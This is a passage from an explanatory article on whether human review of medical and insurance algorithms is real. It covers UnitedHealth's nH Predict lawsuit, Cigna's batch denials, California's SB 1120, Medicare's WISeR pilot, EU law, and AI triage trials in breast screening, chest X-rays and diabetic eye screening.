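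So review will do more harm as AI improves only if physicians keep checking every case and changing right answers at the same rate. Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, physicians who correct it are more likely to introduce errors than to find them. The arithmetic supports him, because a reviewer who catches half of such a system's errors would add more errors than they removed if they changed more than about one in 2,000 right answers to wrong ones. But no trial described here shows a model reaching 99.9% with real patients, and a hospital with a system that good would have little reason to have physicians check every output. It could have them review only escalated cases and samples checked afterwards, so people could still detect a fault.

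The conclusion that patients would be healthier with AI alone is untested. Testing it would require a trial that randomly assigns real patients to an AI's decisions with or without a physician's review, and counts complications and deaths as well as correct diagnoses. Emanuel accepts that such studies are needed and attributes their absence to liability, regulation and payment rules that assume a clinician is in charge. Meanwhile, hospitals where physicians review an AI's proposals before anyone acts on them can collect part of the evidence by recording what the AI proposed, what the physician changed and how the patient fared. For each kind of decision, those records would show whether physicians were correcting more errors than they introduced.

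## Insurers' algorithms and the rule that a person must decide

Health insurers also have records of what their software proposed and what reviewers changed, but little of that information is public. An insurer decides whether to pay for care, not what care a patient needs. But few families can afford months in a nursing facility, so a refusal to pay often ends the care. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong explained in a 2023 ProPublica investigation that American insurance rules require a company physician to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Formally, software that suggests a refusal therefore only gives advice, but its suggestion can decide the claim in practice if the reviewer lacks the time, information or freedom to overrule it.

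### nH Predict and the length of a stay

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over, many of whom receive it through private plans called Medicare Advantage. After leaving hospital, a patient may need daily nursing or therapy in a skilled nursing facility, and the plan pays only while the patient meets Medicare's criteria. In July 2019 UnitedHealth, one of the largest insurers, began using naviHealth to manage these stays, and bought the company the following year.

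naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million others, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. It estimates how long the patient will stay, how much therapy they will receive and how far they will recover. It also estimates their risk of returning to hospital and the help they will need at home. These are forecasts based on similar patients, whereas Medicare's criteria concern what this patient needs. Someone who recovers slowly can still qualify long after the projected date.

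UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of how staff use the forecast. Care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, consult it when they set the date for reviewing whether a stay is still medically necessary. On that date, the coordinator either authorizes more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician. Coordinators may not deny coverage. The company states that its roughly 122 medical directors decide by applying Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and do not rely on nH Predict.

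Even on this account, the forecast influences when somebody asks whether payment should end. A physician who reviews a patient on day 17 may reach a different answer from one who reviews the same patient on day 30. The company says coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgment.

Reporting by STAT, a health news site, suggests they had less freedom than this implies. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, internal documents showed that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes that this was a target for 2023 and that staff who missed it risked discipline, whatever the patient's own physician advised.

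On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, coordinators could rarely deviate from the forecast. If they applied it to an average, a coordinator could extend one patient's stay but would have to shorten another's. Either way, the forecast would work much like a decision, even though the software could not deny anything.

### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

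In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. One was Gene Lokken, who fractured a leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. Potter reports that UnitedHealth's insurance arm covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that the plan did not cover his care after the denial and that appeals followed. The company denies any liability.

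According to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth overrode physicians with a model it knew had a 90% error rate, because it also knew that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. The 90% is the share of challenged denials that patients overturned, not the share of all denials that were wrong. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the 9,980 denials that weren't appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but others with equally strong cases may be too ill to try.

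High reversal rates also occur across the industry. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorization (approval before treatment). According to Potter, patients and providers appealed about 12% of these refusals, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. A high reversal rate is a reason to distrust an insurer's denials, but it does not show whether software caused them. An appeal may also succeed because the physician sends records that the first reviewer never had.

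In October 2024, a US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care had more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. This is consistent with the plaintiffs' account. However, UnitedHealth changed the firm that managed its reviews and the tool at the same time, so the increase cannot be attributed to the tool alone.

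In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth over nH Predict because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two claims survived, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith that goes with it. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the remaining question is whether they did. The answer does not depend on how accurate nH Predict is, so the court will not rule on its accuracy.

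In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict, along with performance reviews and pay data for coordinators and medical directors. Those records could show whether staff were penalized for departing from the forecast, although ArentFox Schiff expects that they won't be made public.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. On 1 September, the court extended a deadline for expert evidence and told the parties to propose new dates for the other steps. In its answer three days later, UnitedHealth noted that the court had not certified a class. No court has found that nH Predict replaced physicians' decisions.

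### Cigna's batch review

Cigna, another large insurer, reviewed claims with a system it called PXDX. An algorithm compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it, and flagged mismatches. Physicians then signed every resulting denial, in batches, according to Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023).

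Cigna's system let its physicians reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, in Becker's, quotes a former Cigna physician as saying, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Rucker and colleagues reported from company documents that physicians had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One physician denied about 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at the average speed.

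Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the system speeds up payment by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. That may well be true of those claims, but the dispute is about claims without the correct codes. Cigna members have sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2026) has scheduled written arguments on a class action into February 2027.

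The two cases differ in what patients stood to lose. Cigna's system dealt mostly with tests and treatments costing a few hundred dollars, and its denials left people with unexpected bills, whereas the end of nursing coverage can force a patient out of a facility. The software differed too. nH Predict draws on millions of patient histories, while PXDX, which Cigna adopted more than a decade before the investigation, did little more than check a list, according to former employees. A reviewer can leave a decision to even very simple software, and a better algorithm would not by itself bring the reviewer back into it.

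### What California requires

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on 1 January 2025. It covers decisions on medical necessity, meaning whether a patient's condition justifies the care. A licensed health professional must make an individual determination for each plan member, and software must not deny or delay care on its own, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) explains. The professional must also review the patient's medical history and other records before deciding, according to OPEN MINDS's *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*.

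The duty to look at the records is the most useful part because an inspector can check it. For example, an inspector who finds that a physician signed fifty denials in ten seconds can conclude that the physician did not read fifty histories. The duty is less useful against pressure on reviewers, since a physician who expects trouble for disagreeing can still meet it by reading the whole file. Federal law may also limit the Act's reach. It overrode most of the claims in the Minnesota case and could override state rules such as SB 1120 for Medicare Advantage plans.

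Both SB 1120 and UnitedHealth's description of its own procedure treat refusals more strictly than approvals. This makes sense for coverage because the patient's physician has already judged the care necessary. A mistaken refusal can leave the patient without treatment, while a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money.

### Medicare's pilot of AI in prior authorization

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, has seldom asked physicians to get permission in advance. Potter reports fewer than 400,000 such reviews in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). Private technology companies now review requests for more than a dozen procedures in six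 states, and CMS invited them to use AI.

*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes two safeguards: a human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But the companies' pay depends on requests that did not lead to a paid claim, so they earn more when requests fail. The appeal safeguard is also limited because, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out, a provider can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim. If the physician will not risk working unpaid, no appeal takes place and the company keeps its payment.

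In Texas, reviewers initially approved about 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after a physician reviewed those that had not passed, according to *Washington Post* numbers cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. The second review therefore reversed the result for about 22 of every 38 requests that failed at first, which suggests it was more than a formality. The first step also delayed many requests that Medicare later approved, although some may have failed only because of missing paperwork.

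Hanson reports that between January and March, CMS sent letters to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and denial patterns it questioned. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained these letters by suing the agency. The group's earlier release of about 1,000 pages contained reports of delayed care and harm to patients, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). These reports show that problems occurred but not how often.

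*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises the first study of the pilot's effects. Over six months, epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states and the other targeted services by about 20%, with no significant change in services outside the pilot. CMS intended a fall, having chosen these services because it considers many of them wasteful. University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop* acknowledges that the study could not determine whether the patients who went without care had needed it. Accurate refusals, wrong refusals, or physicians no longer requesting the services would each produce the same fall.

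Some members of Congress want to stop the pilot, and a bill introduced in December 2025 would ban it. Others, in a June 2026 letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), asked for better data on the time each review takes, the shares of requests that the companies approve, refuse or dismiss, and the rate of appeals.

### When a score counts as a decision in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, applies to decisions about an individual that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the article prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person affected never invokes it. There are exceptions, for instance where the person has given explicit consent.

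In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the loophole that the word "solely" appears to give companies, which could have an employee sign each result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. SCHUFA supplied the score, and a bank decided whether to lend. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* reports that the Court relied on the German court's account that a poor score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases".

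The law firm TLT explains that the Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, the agency that produced the score would not have to explain it, and the bank might not know how the agency had calculated it.

The ruling concerned credit and doesn't cover American insurers' decisions about American patients, but its reasoning applies readily to a forecast of a patient's stay. If a European insurer ended payment on the projected day in almost all cases, a patient could argue that the forecast was the decision, even if a person signed the letter. If physicians examined the records and often extended the stay, the argument would fail. The Court's reasoning depends on how much weight people give the score, not on its accuracy, so even an excellent forecast could count as a decision.

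Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can supervise them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 14 therefore gives the freedom to disagree with the system more direct protection than SB 1120 does.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products, according to Data Protection Report (2026). The later date covers medical devices, according to National Law Review. It is also uncertain whether Article 14 will cover a tool like nH Predict. The Act's list of standalone high-risk uses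 includes pricing and risk assessment in health insurance, and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare. A private insurer's tool for deciding when to stop paying does not clearly fit either category.

### Tests of real review

Time per case is the easiest test to apply, but it is better at exposing cursory reviews than at confirming careful ones. Nobody can read a medical history in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who takes ten minutes may still have spent them looking for reasons to agree. Regulators should ask for the full distribution of review times, because a few long reviews can raise the average and hide thousands of instant ones. In their letter on WISeR, members of Congress asked for the distribution of times between request and decision, but those times include waiting in a queue and could be long even if the clinician's review lasted seconds.

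A reviewer also needs the patient's record, not just the software's summary of it. If the summary leaves out that the patient fell last week, a reviewer who sees only the summary cannot find that out. Insurers can log whether and when the reviewer opened the record.

A reviewer's freedom to disagree with the software is harder to observe because it depends on pay, targets and discipline. One check is to compare how the insurer treats a reviewer who often departs from it and one who rarely does. If only the first has to justify each decision or loses a bonus, the insurer has given reviewers a reason to agree with the software. The pay records in the UnitedHealth case could make this comparison possible.

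The rate of disagreement reflects both the quality of the software and the quality of the review, so it is a less direct measure than it seems. The invented figures below show four ways 100 cases might turn out.

| Software and reviewer | Wrong before review | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Override rate | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, careful reviewer | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1% | 1 |
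| Poor software, inattentive reviewer | 20 | 1 | 0 | 1% | 19 |
| Accurate software, distrustful reviewer | 2 | 1 | 9 | 10% | 10 |
| Poor software, careful reviewer | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 10 |

In the first two rows, reviewers override the software equally often, but one group of patients faces 19 times as many wrong decisions as the other. An insurer that reports a 1% override rate could match either row. A high rate is just as ambiguous, because in the last two rows reviewers change one output in ten, which halves the poor software's errors but multiplies the accurate software's errors by five.

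To tell these possibilities apart, an insurer could give a random sample of cases to physicians who see the full record but not the software's output. If these physicians disagree with the software in 15% of cases while the regular reviewers override it in 1%, the regular reviewers are probably approving outputs they would have rejected on their own. If the independent physicians also disagree in only 1%, the low override rate probably reflects good software. Two physicians should judge each sampled case separately, because physicians also disagree with one another, and that disagreement would otherwise look like software error.

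The insurer could also plant a few wrong outputs among the real ones, as researchers did with physicians in Pakistan, and count how many the reviewers catch. It would have to intercept the planted cases before any patient received a letter.

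## Screening scans that fewer radiologists read

Insurance rules guard most closely against wrong refusals, but in breast screening a false all-clear is more dangerous than a false alarm. If a screening programme tells a woman that her mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) is normal when it shows a cancer, she may not learn of the cancer until she feels a lump. Yet programmes have good reason to want software to pick out the normal scans, because nearly all scans are normal. Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022) report in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* that about 99.4% of Norwegian examinations end without a cancer.

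### Double reading and early detection software

Most European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. In Norway they work separately, and if either sees something suspicious, at least two radiologists meet to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Larsen and colleagues analysed 122,969 examinations from 2009 to 2018. Of these, 8.8% were discussed at such a meeting, 3.2% led to a recall, and 0.61% led to a cancer diagnosis. Another 0.17% were followed by an interval cancer, which is one found after a clear screening and before the next round.

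A second radiologist reads the scans because the first can overlook cancers. In Norway, 23% of the cancers that screening found had been flagged by only one of the two readers. But a second reader doubles the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, clinics hoped that computer-aided detection (CAD), which marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to consider, would serve as a second reader. They adopted it widely in the 2000s, before large studies had tested it in practice. Those studies found no clear gain in accuracy. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite one in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. After CAD was introduced, detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, with no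 matching rise for invasive cancers. CAD also led radiologists to recall more healthy women, and its results did not justify its use in screening.

### MASAI: software sets the number of readers

The Swedish trial that Lång led, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), instead used newer software to decide how many radiologists should read each scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. A program called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

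The radiologists saw the score. For scans scoring 8 or more, they first looked at the scan unmarked and could then see marks at suspicious places. They were told to recall any woman whose scan was in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. If the software could not score a scan, the ordinary procedure applied.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the radiologists found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) also reported the cancers that appeared over the following two years.

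| | Reading with AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. They recalled slightly more women, but the share of healthy women they recalled was almost the same with and without AI.

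Interval cancers are the harder test, because they include the cancers that screening missed and are often more aggressive. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction. The plausible values range from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for less reading work. The trial met that limit, which shows that cutting the reading by almost half did not make screening much worse, but it remains uncertain whether screening improved.

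Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, yet over the whole period doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the extra 65 may be due to chance. Others are probably cancers that double reading would have found a round later, which is the purpose of screening, or cancers that would never have caused harm. The AI group had 23 more in situ cancers, the kind most prone to such overdiagnosis, but about half of these were high-grade and none of the increase was in the lowest grade. The next screening rounds should help distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis, because cancers found early will be missing from later rounds.

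In MASAI, a radiologist read every scan and decided whether it was normal. The AI determined whether a second radiologist would read it too. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". Lång and colleagues left the decision about whether a scan was normal to radiologists partly because the law on software that reads scans alone is unsettled.

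Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a British trial that goes slightly further by testing software in place of the second reader. The trial is enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites, and it too keeps one person reading every scan.

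### When nobody reads the scan

MASAI's figures give reason to question how much that person contributes. Lång and colleagues divided roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group by risk score.

| AI score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The software rated three-quarters of the scans low-risk, and radiologists found six of the 244 cancers in that group. The group may have contained more, because a radiologist who reads a scan alone and knows the software rated it low-risk may look less carefully.

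In Córdoba, Spain, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested what would happen if radiologists skipped some breast-screening scans. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the trial, which included 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024 and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. Under the tested method, the Transpara software labelled scans scoring 1 to 7 as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Every scan also went through ordinary double reading, so the researchers could compare both methods on the same women and no woman depended on the software alone.

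The software labelled 19,917 scans normal, which cut the radiologists' readings by 63.6%. The AI method found 228 cancers, 30 more than the 198 found by ordinary double reading, but it also recalled about 220 more women (5.5% instead of 4.8%). The researchers had allowed recalls to rise by up to 5% in relative terms, but they rose by 14.8%, so the method failed that test, according to OncoDaily. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it passed, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers.

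The two methods together found 252 cancers. Double reading missed 54 of them (21%) and the AI method missed 24 (10%). Eleven of those 24 were in scans that the software labelled normal, and radiologists using the software missed or dismissed the other 13. These rates leave out cancers that both methods missed, which the trial could not count.

All 54 of the extra cancers were in scans that people still read, with the software's help. Leaving the low-risk scans unread reduced radiologists' work but missed 11 cancers. A programme could therefore find the extra cancers without missing those 11 if radiologists kept reading every scan, but two radiologists would have to read about 3,600 low-risk scans between them for each of the 11.

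Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis scans, which combine X-rays from several angles into a layered picture. Based on the workload figures for each type of scan, the software appears to have passed one such cancer in about 1,000 tomosynthesis scans, but only one in about 5,400 ordinary mammograms, which is close to the Swedish rate. With so few cancers, the difference could be partly due to chance. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a more encouraging Norwegian analysis of 30,724 tomosynthesis scans, which estimated that a similar method would save about 70% of the reading and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

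Radiologists also act on information that a score leaves out. In MASAI, about a quarter of the recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 were made because the woman had reported a symptom such as a lump. A programme that leaves low-risk scans unread needs a rule that sends women who report symptoms to a clinician whatever their score.

### Choosing the cut-off for 10,000 women

The score below which nobody reads a scan determines how much reading radiologists are spared and how many cancers are missed. The figures below scale the results of Larsen and colleagues to 10,000 screened women, on the assumption that the software gives each score to exactly a tenth of the scans and that radiologists read the remaining scans just as they did without AI.

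| Who reads what | Readings | Cancers found | Missed, compared with double reading | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | 20,000 | 61.2 | 0 | 256 |
| One reads scores 1–7, two read 8–10 | 13,000 | 60.7 | 0.5 | 233 |
| Nobody reads scores 1–5, two read the rest | 10,000 | 59.8 | 1.4 | 201 |
| Nobody reads scores 1–7, two read the rest | 6,000 | 58.5 | 2.7 | 150 |
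| Nobody reads scores 1–9, two read the rest | 2,000 | 53.1 | 8.1 | 64 |

Each increase in the cut-off for leaving scans unread saves less work per missed cancer. If a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, leaving scores 1 to 5 unread saves about 145 hours for each cancer missed. Raising the cut-off from 5 to 7 saves about 61 hours for each additional missed cancer, and raising it from 7 to 9 saves only 15. The real savings from the lowest scores are probably smaller, because low-risk scans are quicker to read.

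Saving 15 hours of radiologists' time does not justify missing a cancer. Whether saving 145 hours does depends on how the radiologists would use the time. If they spent it examining women who already had symptoms, they might find more cancers than were missed, but if the hospital cut their posts, there would be no extra detections to offset the missed cancers.

The table also leaves out any help the software gives with the scans that people still read. For every 10,000 women, double reading misses about 17 cancers that appear before the next round. If the software's scores and marks helped radiologists catch three of these, a programme that left scans scored 1 to 7 unread would find 61.5 cancers, slightly more than double reading does. The figure of three is assumed, but it is modest beside the gains in Sweden and Spain. The women who gained would not be the same as those who lost, however,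 and the programme could still miss a cancer that two radiologists would have seen.

In ordinary screening, radiologists have the authority to call a scan normal, and they use it thousands of times a year. When a cut-off is used instead, the committee or manufacturer that sets it makes that decision once, in advance, for everyone, and no clinician decides the individual case.

### ChestLink: normal X-rays without a radiologist

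Software with this authority is already on sale for chest X-rays. ChestLink is made by Oxipit, a Lithuanian company that the Swedish medical imaging company Sectra bought in April 2026. It issues final reports, with no radiologist involved, on adult X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence. All other X-rays go to a radiologist with possible findings marked, as Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* explains. In 2022 ChestLink became the first autonomous chest X-ray product to receive European certification in Class IIb, a category for medium- to high-risk devices, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. ChestLink can clear a patient but cannot diagnose one, unlike the software that detects diabetic eye disease on its own.

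Oxipit introduces the product gradually. Before installation, the company runs a clinic's own X-rays through the system to see what share the system can clear with high certainty. After installation, Oxipit evaluates the results before letting the system report alone, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*. Oxipit says pilot sites processed more than 500,000 X-rays with 99% sensitivity (the share of abnormal X-rays that the software did not pass as normal) and no clinically relevant errors (AuntMinnie, *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*).

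Louis Plesner's group at the University of Copenhagen independently tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients. The software labeled about 1% of the abnormal X-rays as normal, whereas the radiologists who wrote the original reports had missed abnormalities in about 28%. For critical findings, the rates were 0.2% for the software and 6.5% for the radiologists.

Those figures favor the software, because it could avoid misses by declining to answer and the radiologists could not. AuntMinnie reports that ChestLink could have removed up to 28% of the normal X-rays from the radiologists' work. Most patients in the sample had something abnormal, so this was only about 8% of all the X-rays. Some of the radiologists' omissions may also have been old or minor changes that they saw no reason to mention. The comparison still supports letting the software clear the few X-rays it rates with the most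 confidence, which is the only use its makers propose.

Certification does not settle whether a hospital may use the product this way. Oxipit (2025) acknowledged after a conference debate that Britain's regulations on medical radiation do not currently permit autonomous reporting unless certain conditions are met. The company said concerns fade if a radiologist can sign off the automatic report and the hospital has robust quality checks. But a radiologist who signs reports without looking at the X-rays would be in much the same position as Cigna's physicians, and looking at every X-ray would save little time.

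### Dividing the cases

In a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed that radiologists and AI should stop doing the same task side by side. They wrote that pairing humans with AI had produced disappointing results, partly because of automation bias and algorithm aversion. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. Topol later called the superiority of autonomous AI unproven.

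They describe three ways to separate the roles. The AI can work first, for instance by assembling the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can work first and leave the report and follow-up recommendations to the AI. Or a department can divide the cases, so that AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest. The Córdoba method and ChestLink both divide cases. A department could also switch methods over the course of a day, for example by having AI go first on overnight chest X-rays and the radiologist go first when teaching.

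Dividing cases between AI and radiologists has a clear advantage over having a person review every scan, because radiologists cannot overrule a correct clearance on a scan they never see. In the Norwegian figures, leaving scans with scores of 1 to 7 unread would avoid recalling 106 of the 256 healthy women whom double reading would recall, but it would also miss 2.7 cancers.

MASAI complicates the argument, because its radiologists read with the software's help and did well. Its designers expected the score to bias them and tried to use that bias. Radiologists should recall fewer healthy women if they know a scan is low-risk, and miss fewer cancers if they know it is high-risk. Shared reading can evidently work if a programme tells radiologists how likely a cancer is before they look. Mammography therefore gives no general reason to keep people and software apart, but it does give a reason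 to stop having two radiologists read scans that almost never show cancer.

Some opponents want to improve the partnership between clinicians and AI instead. *Beyond autonomy* argues for AI as a teammate, not an autonomous doctor. It cites a study in which high-performing clinicians' accuracy fell by almost 50% when they used AI, because they abandoned correct judgments when the AI disagreed. This is an odd argument for teamwork, since the harm arose when clinicians and AI judged the same case, which Rajpurkar and Topol want to avoid. British professional bodies for radiology and medical physics also want AI to enhance their members' work rather than replace it, according to SoR's *The AI healthcare ‘revolution’ must be led by expert clinicians* (2026).

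A more practical worry is that radiologists will lose skill. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* lists deskilling, the loss of a clinician's own ability after relying on a tool, among the risks of AI and describes trainees as especially vulnerable. In MASAI's first analysis, radiologists found cancer in about one of every 164 women screened with AI, and in one of every 39 whose scans scored 8 to 10. Radiologists who read only scans scoring 8 to 10 would see more cancers in a day but far less of the normal variation they need to recognise, and might come to expect disease.

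It would also be hard to notice if the software got worse. A new X-ray machine or a software update could shift the scores, and radiologists who read no low-risk scans would not see the cancers the software was starting to miss. Checking a sample would help only a little. Suppose 7,000 of every 10,000 women's scans go unread, radiologists check a random 5% of those, and one unread scan in 5,000 contains a visible cancer. They would find about one cancer for every 140,000 women screened. Programmes would instead have to match unread scans with cancer registries, where a decline could take two years to show. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* calls for a national system to monitor such tools after hospitals install them.

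The College also wants a national discussion of liability. If a radiologist misses a cancer, a court can ask whether a reasonably competent colleague would have seen it. If no radiologist read the scan, the claim must be made against the programme that chose the cut-off or the company that made the software, and a low average error rate may be a weak defence when the cancer is clearly visible. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, an earlier study of older software, found seven cancers among the scans scoring 1 to 5. Radiologists who reviewed those scans afterwards judged six of the seven clearly visible.

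## Eye screening for diabetes without a physician's reading

Software that screens for diabetic retinopathy reports both normal and abnormal results, whereas ChestLink reports only normal ones. The disease develops when high blood sugar damages the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. It is the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults. Treatment works best early, often before the patient notices symptoms, so physicians advise regular eye examinations.

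On 11 April 2018, the FDA allowed IDx, a company in Iowa, to market IDx-DR, a program for use in primary care. It was the first authorized device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image or the result, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA approves landmark AI device*. The company is now called Digital Diagnostics, and the product is called LumineticsCore. The authorization covers adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy.

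### From the camera to the referral

One of the clinic's regular staff takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. An algorithm checks within seconds whether the photographs are sharp, well exposed and aimed at the right part of the retina. If they aren't, the operator retakes them. In the trial that led to authorization, if three attempts failed, the operator widened the patient's pupils with drops and made up to three more.

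Once the photographs pass, separate detectors search them for signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines these findings into one of two results. ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) gives the first as "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional". "More than mild" includes macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that can threaten sight. The second result is negative and comes with an instruction to screen the patient again in 12 months.

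If the photographs are still too poor after the drops, the patient gets no result, and the clinic has to arrange another kind of examination. Some clinics refer these patients to a specialist, as they do patients with a positive result.

The software has the most authority over the patients it clears, because the specialist never sees them. A negative result takes effect without anyone acting on it, and a year may pass before anyone looks at the patient's retina again. Patients with a positive result are referred to an eye specialist, who examines everyone who attends, decides whether the disease is really there and chooses any treatment. A false alarm therefore leads to an unnecessary appointment but not, by itself, to an injection or laser surgery. A positive result is close to advice, because nothing further happens unless someone makes the appointment and the patient keeps it.

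### The pivotal trial

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites between January and July 2017. None had a known history of retinopathy, and the researchers excluded anyone with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters. The operators had no experience photographing eyes and received four hours of training.

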